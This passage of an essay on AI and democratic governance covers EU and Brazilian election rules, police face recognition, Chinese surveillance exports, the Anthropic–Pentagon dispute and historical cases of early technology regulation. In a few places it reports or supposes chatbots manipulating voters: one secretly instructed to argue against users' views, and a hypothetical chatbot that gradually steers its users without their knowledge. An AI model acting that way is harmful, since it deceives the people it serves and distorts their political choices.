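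It is doubtful whether these conditions cover AI persuasion of voters. Velez and colleagues, for example, secretly instructed a chatbot to argue against its users' views on basic income. The hidden instruction could count as deceptive, but a regulator would also have to show that the arguments impaired people's ability to decide, even though they mostly gave reasons. The regulator would then have to show that a changed opinion or vote is a significant harm, which the Act does not settle. An openly persuasive chatbot that used accurate facts would almost certainly be legal, and European Commission guidelines from February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. No authority is known to have punished anyone for political manipulation under the ban.

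Another part of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready.

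The labelling duties are simpler. Providers must tell people when they are talking to a machine and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter requirements for satire and art. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, though the Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception would probably have covered the articles that Iranian operators polished with ChatGPT and placed with real editors. Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot also does nothing to rebut its arguments.

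The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing the capability in the experiments. It lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess and reduce, alongside help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations, and mentions conversations over several turns and influence that people cannot detect. Most leading American developers signed at least the part of the code that covers manipulation, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires these developers to manage such risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine model developers.

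The code requires developers to look for the problem before release, so it applies before the AI is used, but its reach is limited. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to need these checks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The small open model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to persuade falls far below that threshold. The code can influence what the largest companies release, but it will not stop a campaign from training its own persuasive model.

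The table omits the EU's regulation of political advertising because it applies with or without AI. Since October 2025, political advertisements must state who paid for them and whether they targeted particular people, and the accompanying information must disclose any use of AI in the targeting. Advertisers may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertisements in the three months before a vote. The regulation had its largest effect before anyone enforced it, when Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU. That removed a channel that AI-made advertisements would have used and that small parties had used to reach voters. The regulation does not affect unpaid posts from fake accounts or what a chatbot tells its users.

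### Brazil's attempt to keep chatbots neutral

Brazil went further than the EU in 2026 by regulating what ordinary chatbots may tell voters. Its 2024 rules already required campaigns to disclose their own chatbots and banned those chatbots from posing as the candidate or any other real person. The new resolution prohibits AI companies from letting their chatbots rank, recommend or favour candidates, even if a user asks.

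Tests soon after the rule took effect found little sign that chatbots were complying. Reporters at the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates were, and all three ranked them (The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026)). The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro put about a dozen election questions to seven chatbots in March, before the rule applied, and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78% (ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026)).

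The rise came from a single product, Meta AI, so it is weaker evidence about the rule than it seems. Meta AI went from ranking candidates in none of its answers to ranking them in all of its answers, after Meta replaced the underlying model in April. Across the other six chatbots, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. ITS Rio also counted any ordering of candidates as a ranking, including lists based on opinion polls, and some of those answers explicitly declined to recommend anyone. Reading that Lula leads the polls is different from receiving the sort of sustained argument that changed opinions in the experiments. The test does show that, two months after the rule took effect, the chatbots were still not neutral in the sense it requires.

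The resolution sets no specific penalty for breaking this rule, probably because the court is not allowed to create new penalties. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order daily fines, but that it had not fixed the amounts in advance and companies could contest them. Federal prosecutors agreed to receive the institute's reports and contact any AI company that broke the rules (MPF, 2026). A prosecutor's letter may be enough to make a company comply if it has an office in Brazil and a reputation to protect, but it would have no effect on someone running an open model privately.

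## When governments limited their own use of AI surveillance

A rule on AI surveillance restricts the government itself, whereas a ban on election deepfakes restricts a tool that legislators' opponents could use against them. The police forces and ministries that use surveillance technology also advise on the law or draft it, and they can use the technology freely until there is a rule. They also hold most of the evidence. Voters can see a fake advertisement, but people whose faces a camera has compared with a watchlist usually never find out.

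American states have been quicker to regulate other people's use of AI than their own. By Kelly Born's count in the Gulf Times, 47 states have laws on AI deepfakes and only 15 restrict police use of face recognition, although American police were using face recognition about 16 years before deepfakes appeared. Self-interest doesn't explain the whole gap, because many deepfake laws target sexual images, which hardly anyone defends, while face recognition helps police catch criminals. London's Metropolitan Police credited live face recognition with more than 1,000 arrests between January 2024 and July 2025. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a government that delays a rule does so because it likes the power or because it thinks voters like the arrests.

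### Police face recognition in three places

The London borough of Newham connected face recognition to its street cameras in 1998, and police in Tampa, Florida, used it to scan the crowd at the Super Bowl in January 2001. These searches for thieves were not political, so the regulatory lag in the table starts from the first known use on protesters in each country or union.

| Rule | First known use on protesters there | In force | Lag in months | What happened next |
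|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: ban on use by city departments | April 2015 (US) | July 2019 | 51 | Police asked other forces to run searches |
| California: ban on use with police body cameras | April 2015 (US) | January 2020 | 57 | Expired in January 2023 |
| New Orleans: ban on police use | April 2015 (US) | December 2020 | 68 | Council loosened it in July 2022 |
| Virginia: ban on local police use without the legislature's approval | April 2015 (US) | July 2021 | 75 | Legislature loosened it from July 2022 |
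| EU: ban on live use by police, with exceptions | By August 2018 (Germany) | February 2025 | At least 78 | Hungary widened police use in March 2025 |
| UK: no specific statute by December 2025 | March 2018 | | At least 93 | Government consulted on a law |

All of these rules came after the first use. The shortest lag was twice as long as South Korea's for election deepfakes, though the EU took even longer to require labels on deepfakes.

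During the 2015 protests in Baltimore over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody, officers ran photographs from social media through face recognition to find people with outstanding warrants. The public learned of this only in 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union obtained documents describing it. Collingridge's information problem is worse when police use the technology, because legislators may not know there is anything to regulate.

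San Francisco became the first large American city to ban government use of facial recognition, at a time when its police did not depend on it. But in 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that police there and in Austin, Texas, which had a similar ban, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

New Orleans and Virginia soon loosened their bans on police use of facial recognition. After a rise in violent crime, the New Orleans council voted to let police request searches when investigating violent offences, 19 months after banning them. Virginia replaced its ban after exactly a year with conditions, including a minimum accuracy of 98% in federal tests. These decisions show that limits on the police are vulnerable when crime rises, but not that surveillance had disabled democracy, because elected legislators made both openly. New Orleans police then went beyond even the looser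 rule. From 2023 a private camera network sent officers live alerts when it recognised a wanted person, and the police chief paused the alerts only in 2025, as *The Washington Post* was preparing to report on them.

British police used live face recognition under their general powers and data protection law. In March 2018 South Wales Police scanned people outside an arms fair in Cardiff, including a protester named Ed Bridges, who sued. The Court of Appeal ruled for him in August 2020. It found that the force's policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, and that the force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. South Wales Police stopped using the technology, rewrote its policies and then resumed. The ruling improved the way police used live face recognition, but Parliament still had not passed a dedicated law when the Home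 Office, the ministry in charge of policing, opened a consultation on one in December 2025.

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. The Act does not cover national security, and it treats searches of recorded images as high-risk without banning them. The ban would therefore not have stopped the first known political use of face recognition in the EU, in which Hamburg police searched recordings of the violent 2017 protests against the G20 summit.

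Hungary tested the limits of the EU rule within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament gave police a legal basis to ban the Budapest Pride march and to identify people who attended it by face recognition. The AI Act's ban on police face recognition covers only live use, so whether Hungary broke it depended partly on how quickly police compared the images. Tens of thousands marched anyway in June. Police announced in July that they would not take action against participants, whose numbers protected them more clearly than the Act did.

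### What face recognition did to protest in China

China offers the most direct evidence on whether surveillance helps a government stay in control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest that news sources reported there between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. Police and other security bodies signed 28,023 of those contracts with companies that make face recognition.

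Police in China bought more AI surveillance technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for technology, which could explain the pattern, so the economists used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in one prefecture turn out, and it has no obvious connection with the police budget. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, and the unrest they predicted raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

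They then tested whether the technology reduced later protest, by asking how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it. Their basic estimate amounts to:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police AI

All quantities are in standard deviations, and the stock is set to zero in an average prefecture. The effect is 0.92 there and 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture whose stock is one standard deviation higher. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, an equivalent increase in the combined stock cut the effect by more than half. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

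Prefectures choose how much AI to buy, so well-run ones might have both more AI and fewer protests. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against this explanation. The estimate is also imprecise. In the basic version, the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to about half. The result is firmer when the calculation allows for population.

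*AI-tocracy* also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early version of the change that would let a ruler govern with fewer people who might refuse an order. The companies selling the AI also came to benefit from repression. Within two years of winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. Its chance of starting to export tripled.

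Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can sustain each other, though they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI. Protests in November 2022, after their data end, showed the limits of control through AI. Crowds in many Chinese cities opposed covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Chinese citizens could not vote out their government even before it bought the cameras, so AI did not take away their chance to regulate surveillance, but it does make such a chance harder to regain once lost.

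### Exporting the systems

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, and the United States had 215. Mature democracies imported more than twice as many systems per country as autocracies and weak democracies did. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, and bought more from it in years of domestic unrest, but mature democracies showed no such pattern.

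Those purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. That doesn't prove the cameras caused the decline, because a government that is already cracking down will buy equipment to help it do so. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* tries to separate cause from effect by comparing what happened in countries that received technology from the Chinese company Huawei with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without it. The technology led to more digital repression in autocracies but had no detectable effect in democracies, which the study connects with democracies being more likely to have laws on such technology. If that explanation is right, the result is some of the best evidence for having safeguards in place before a system arrives. But democracies also have courts, a free press and competitive elections, and the comparison can't show how much of the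 protection comes from surveillance law.

Governments have kept buying surveillance technology. Eleven African countries have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese systems that recognise faces and track cars, and Nigeria alone has spent over $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study behind these figures, told CIVICUS, a civil society alliance, that governments use the systems to monitor dissent. A University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), argues that researchers have substantially overstated China's export of repression. China's many deals with democracies give some support to that view, since a contract for cameras doesn't show how the buyer will use them.

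### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the clearest attempt to limit federal use of AI surveillance came from a supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

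Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. The company also said AI made kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

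Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government usually applies that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

The Pentagon's written case was about whether it could trust Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that the company could alter the model's safeguards and weights. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over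 Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic said that the episode was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote switch.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had used two laws against it. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misapplied the first law. The court noted that Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that his department had kept negotiating afterwards. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

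On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority read the second law, passed in 2018, as covering any supplier that can manipulate a product so that it refuses a function, whatever its motive. They reasoned that Anthropic can do this because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version for ever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

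The majority is right that a supplier influences every new version of its model, but this is true of all AI suppliers, so on this reading the Pentagon could apply the label to any that refused its terms. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive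 in three major cases since 2018.

### When a contract does the work of a statute

Anthropic's restrictions applied from the start of the government's use, unlike every law on police face recognition in the table. A company can write a condition into its terms in days, without a majority in Congress, but a contract is otherwise a weak substitute for a statute.

A supplier's restrictions apply only to its own products, and the Pentagon can buy from other suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see directly how the department used Claude. If an analyst had used the model to build files on American protesters, the company might never have known. Because the customer was the government, it could also do much more than cancel the contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that it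 might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the restrictions.

The Pentagon's objection is also reasonable on democratic grounds. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company with different politics could use the same kind of clause to block something that voters want. But this is a reason to leave the decision to Congress rather than to the department. A statute against AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans would have settled that half of the dispute, because the Pentagon's own formula of "all lawful uses" would then have excluded it.

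Existing US law leaves much of the government's use of AI unrestricted. The Constitution restricts searches, but federal agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine such records into a profile of each person. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop most of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The main rule on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, is a Pentagon directive that the department wrote and can revise.

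If AI workforces ever replace soldiers and officials who could refuse a president's orders, it will matter that the president still needs the cooperation of a supplier that can say no. The dispute shows how severely a government can penalize a supplier for refusing. Congress could still pass both restrictions, but the president, who heads the government they would restrain, might veto them.

### Systems stopped after they were in use

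Courts have sometimes stopped governments from using surveillance systems that were already in operation. A Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020. In Buenos Aires, the city government began using live face recognition to find fugitives in 2019. A judge suspended the system in April 2022, three years after it started, finding that officials had requested data on far more people than were on the list of fugitives, including leading politicians. Later that year, another judge ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, without the required oversight.

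California's legislature also restricted police use of face recognition, without a scandal to prompt it. Police in San Diego County had used the technology on phones and tablets since 2012, and scanned people more than 65,000 times between 2016 and 2018. The county shut the programme down when the state's ban on face recognition with body cameras and similar devices took effect in January 2020, so seven years of use had not made it indispensable. But the ban had an expiry date, and legislators let it lapse after three years. An expiry date was useful in California's first deepfake law because it forced a review, but in a rule that restrains the police, it lets them wait for the restriction to end.

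In each of these cases, the system belonged to a welfare agency, a city or a county. A court or a higher level of government could give the agency or local government orders, and it obeyed. None of the cases involved an army or a national intelligence service, which work in secret and often receive deference from courts. When the appeals court in Washington refused in April 2026 to suspend the designation of Anthropic, it weighed the company's financial losses against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict.

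Voters can make limits on surveillance less dependent on officials' goodwill. In November 2020, residents of Portland, Maine, voted to strengthen their city's ban on face recognition, although the police there were not using the technology. The new version lets people sue if the city breaks the ban, so enforcement no longer depends on the city government.

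## Early and late regulation of earlier technologies

Portland's voters were unusual in strengthening a ban on something their police were not doing. Legislators have seldom regulated a technology before anyone used it, and supporters of the closing-window argument take this as a warning. But their argument also depends on late regulation failing, and the historical evidence for that is much weaker.

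### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, calls it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle. She took part in the negotiations on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

The ban on blinding laser weapons came early only because the weapons developed slowly. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. When Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, although American companies had been developing them under military contracts for a decade. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC brought together laser engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers to work out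 what the weapons would do. These experts could predict the injuries from what was already known about lasers and eyes, whereas nobody could predict a persuasive chatbot's effect on an electorate in the same way.

Governments became interested when blinding lasers were about to go on sale. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, and its leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as one of the laser's uses. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. During the Vienna conference the ICRC's president told Inter Press Service that there was still time for a ban but "tomorrow it may be too late". The United States had already changed sides. According to Human Rights Watch, it approved a contract for 50 prototypes on 31 August and renounced deliberate blinding the next day. The army cancelled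 the programme in October.

Armies gave up little by agreeing to the ban on permanently blinding lasers. Crootof (2015) points out in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that they could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections, and the negotiators left out the production ban.

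The rule has mostly held, as far as anyone can tell without inspections. Within three weeks of its adoption, a US Army lawyer argued that it banned only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. The defence secretary rejected that reading the following May (Peters 1996, *Blinding Laser Weapons*). Crootof wrote in November 2015 that no member had ever broken the ban. Two weeks later, a Chinese military newspaper reported that China was updating its "blinding laser weapons" (Futurism, *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement*). Despite the name, these may not blind people permanently, and weapons that only dazzle are legal. Ukraine's military has also blamed lasers for eye injuries among its soldiers, but this has not been independently confirmed.

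In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare many attempts to restrict weapons and conclude that early bans work better when they target a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details. In 1899, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany got round the ban in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters. Texas made a similar mistake in 2019 when it banned deepfake videos but not cloned voices.

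### Recombinant DNA

Scientists acted to limit the risks of genetic engineering before governments did. In 1972 researchers reported a way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. Some of them feared that a harmless gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments until they understood the danger. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that everyone complied.

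In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under strict precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976. For each kind of experiment, the guidelines specified a level of laboratory security and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. Universities that broke the guidelines could lose their funding.

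Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 to regulate recombinant DNA research, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and private companies could choose whether to follow the NIH rules (Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). Some towns made the rules compulsory. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a panel that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business heard more than 75 hours of testimony before recommending that Harvard and MIT continue the research under slightly stricter conditions.

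Berg believes the process worked because scientists settled the matter before a committed opposition formed, and he doubts it would work where people have money at stake. But money was already involved. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976 (Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but did not mention the breach when they announced their success in May. Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, while Yi considers it evidence that the rules did little to control commercial competition.

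The feared diseases never appeared. Berg says that hundreds of millions of experiments have caused no documented harm to public health. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. Acting early therefore did little harm, even though the danger turned out to be slight, because officials could loosen the rules as they learned more. A statute might have been much harder to change.

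### Subliminal advertising

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, said he had flashed the messages "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for audiences to notice. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half. His announcement alarmed people for much the same reason that AI persuasion does now, because it suggested that a company or politician could influence people without their knowing.

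Broadcasters responded within months. The American industry's code of conduct soon ruled out subliminal messages, and by 1964 British law banned them on commercial television. Bills in the US Congress failed. Vicary would not release his data, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little to mean anything. Later researchers concluded that he had probably made the experiment up. Laboratory studies have found small effects at most, for example on which drink thirsty people choose.

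The rules against subliminal advertising have held, but people give up little by obeying them. In the 2000 US presidential campaign, a Republican advertisement attacking Al Gore's health plan showed the word "RATS" for a thirtieth of a second. The Federal Communications Commission made inquiries but imposed no penalty. Belief in the danger of subliminal messages has also persisted without good evidence. The EU's AI Act lists subliminal techniques first among the forms of manipulation it bans, but probably allows chatbots to argue openly with voters. A rule based on a false alarm may do no direct harm, but it can keep attention on the wrong technique for decades.

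### Landmines and the ozone layer

The conference that banned blinding lasers had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, but it failed to do so that autumn, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for generations and considered them indispensable, so governments seemed to have waited too long to restrict them.

Campaigners against anti-personnel mines publicised photographs of people who had lost limbs and collected evidence that the mines had little effect on who won wars. In 1996 Canada opened negotiations outside the United Nations, under rules that let states decide by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block a treaty. The negotiations took 14 months. China, India, Russia and the United States did not join the resulting ban, but *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) credits it with almost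 ending the use, production and sale of these mines.

The mine ban has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines across much of the country. By February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined (SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*). An earlier treaty without Russia would have had the same weakness, though it would have left fewer old mines in the ground. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, another late rule, has a similar record. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports far fewer casualties since that ban's adoption, but also its first withdrawal, by Lithuania.

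Governments did better with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators from about 1930 and later in spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage, but companies kept making CFCs for other uses. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs and allowed members to tighten the limits as the science improved. They later agreed to phase out CFCs almost completely.

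Every country has since joined, and members have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, accepted international limits once it expected to sell substitutes. Scientists can also detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexplained increase in emissions of one banned gas. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Regulation still came late enough that scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066.

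### Social media after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz that about 270,000 people had installed, which also collected information about their friends. The company had worked for Ted Cruz's and then Donald Trump's presidential campaigns. Nobody has shown that its methods changed an election, and in 2020 the British data regulator concluded that most of them were in common use.

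The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, almost two years before the scandal broke, but the law did not apply until 25 May 2018. That was ten weeks after the revelations and 29 months after *The Guardian* first reported on the company's work for Cruz. The British regulator therefore had to use an older law, which capped fines at £500,000. Under the new law, it could have fined Facebook up to 4% of its worldwide revenue, or about $1.6 billion.

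The United States also relied on an existing rule when the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking privacy promises it had made in a 2012 settlement. California passed a general privacy law three months after the scandal. Congress held hearings but passed no such law in the following seven years. The scandal therefore led to different results, depending largely on what each government had already prepared.

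Social media may also have done damage that data protection could not address. *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* (Just Security, 2024) cites a 2004 Pew Research Center finding that fears about the internet's effect on democratic debate had not been borne out. It argues that the real effects became clear only when they were nearly irreversible. Its best example is local newspapers, many of which closed after advertisers moved online. Its claims about polarisation and distrust are harder to assess, because both have many other causes.

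### Why visible harm usually comes first

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), defines the term more narrowly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. It must also affect an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at about the same time.

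A focusing event gives legislators, who always have more problems than time, a reason to choose one, and it weakens opponents who have been saying that nothing is wrong. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed a law 17 months later. But legislators also need proposals to act on. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more serious discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, partly because engineers and scientists who studied earthquakes had proposals ready.

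A law passed after one disaster can help prevent a later one. In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a government drug reviewer, used this requirement to delay approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Nobody in 1938 had foreseen thalidomide, but the law let officials demand safety evidence before any new drug was sold.

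AI-enabled control may not produce an event of this kind. A chatbot that slowly steered its users, or a government that gradually replaced officials with obedient software, would harm people a little at a time, and many would never know. Public alarm is also a poor measure of harm. Vicary's experiment and Cambridge Analytica both caused outrage without evidence that they had changed many people's behaviour, while local newspapers closed one by one without a comparable scandal. The campaign against blinding lasers offers some hope, because campaigners used a sales leaflet and a prototype to show the danger before there were victims.

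### What made regulation possible

The six cases differ in how much people wanted the technology, how many could make it, how easily others could check compliance, and whether the technology gave political power to those who opposed regulating it.

| Technology | Military or commercial value | Producers | Checking compliance | Did it strengthen the rule's opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low, since armies had alternatives | About eight countries developing them | Hard without inspections | No |
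| Recombinant DNA | High and rising | Universities, then companies | Easier where the NIH paid for the work | Slightly, through early commercial interests |
| Subliminal advertising | Probably close to none | Any advertiser or broadcaster | Possible by examining the film | No |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, though armies thought it high | Dozens of countries | Partly, through stockpile reports and injuries | Not in domestic politics |
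| CFCs | High until substitutes appeared | A few large companies | Easy, by testing the air | Only through profits |
| Social media data | Very high | A few large platforms | Hard from outside | Yes, since politicians campaign with it |

Valuable technologies could still be regulated when users had a substitute, as the makers and buyers of CFCs did. Having few producers also helped but was not essential, since the landmine ban worked fairly well despite dozens of producers. How late regulation came seems to have mattered less than these factors. The comparison is discouraging for AI persuasion because a campaign has no obvious substitute for a tool that wins votes, anyone can adapt an open-weight model, and outsiders may never see the conversations.

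### Technologies that helped their owners resist rules

Long before AI, broadcasting could strengthen the people a rule would restrain. According to the closing-window argument, AI is new because it could do this.

Whether a technology is regulated depends partly on whether it helps or threatens the people in power. Rulers have often tried to ban weapons that threatened their own position, including the crossbow and early firearms. Peters notes that historians suspect the medieval Church condemned the crossbow because peasants could use it to kill knights. In 1927, less than seven years after the first commercial radio stations began reporting on politics, the US Congress required stations to treat rival candidates equally, a rule still in force. Its members had a personal reason to worry about station owners who favoured their opponents.

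In Germany, radio favoured whoever governed. Maja Adena and other economists found in 2015 that it slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while earlier governments controlled the programmes, but was winning Hitler votes within weeks of his becoming chancellor in January 1933. Franz von Papen's government had put the stations under full state control the previous year, so Hitler could use them as soon as he took office. Radio helped him, but he destroyed German democracy with emergency powers, arrests and violence.

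Silvio Berlusconi's television channels in Italy are a closer test of whether a technology can be used to prevent its own regulation. In 1984 judges in three regions stopped his channels from broadcasting nationwide, and the prime minister, a friend of his, restored them by decree within days. In 1994 Berlusconi became prime minister, and the Constitutional Court ruled that one owner could not keep three national channels. The following year, his channels campaigned against a proposal to limit private owners to one channel each, and voters rejected it. In 2004 his second government passed a law that let him keep all three.

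By one estimate, early access to Silvio Berlusconi's television channels raised his party's vote by about one percentage point, so television alone does not explain his success. His opponents also governed from 1996 to 2001 without breaking up his company. His control of television probably helped him block a rule limiting that control for decades, but he lost the elections of 1996 and 2006. In Poland, the Law and Justice party turned public television into a party mouthpiece from 2016 and still lost its majority in 2023.

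These cases suggest that a technology can protect its owner from a particular rule long before it can protect a government from voters. They also come from a time when broadcasters needed journalists and technicians and anyone could watch the programmes and see the bias, two limits that AI might remove.

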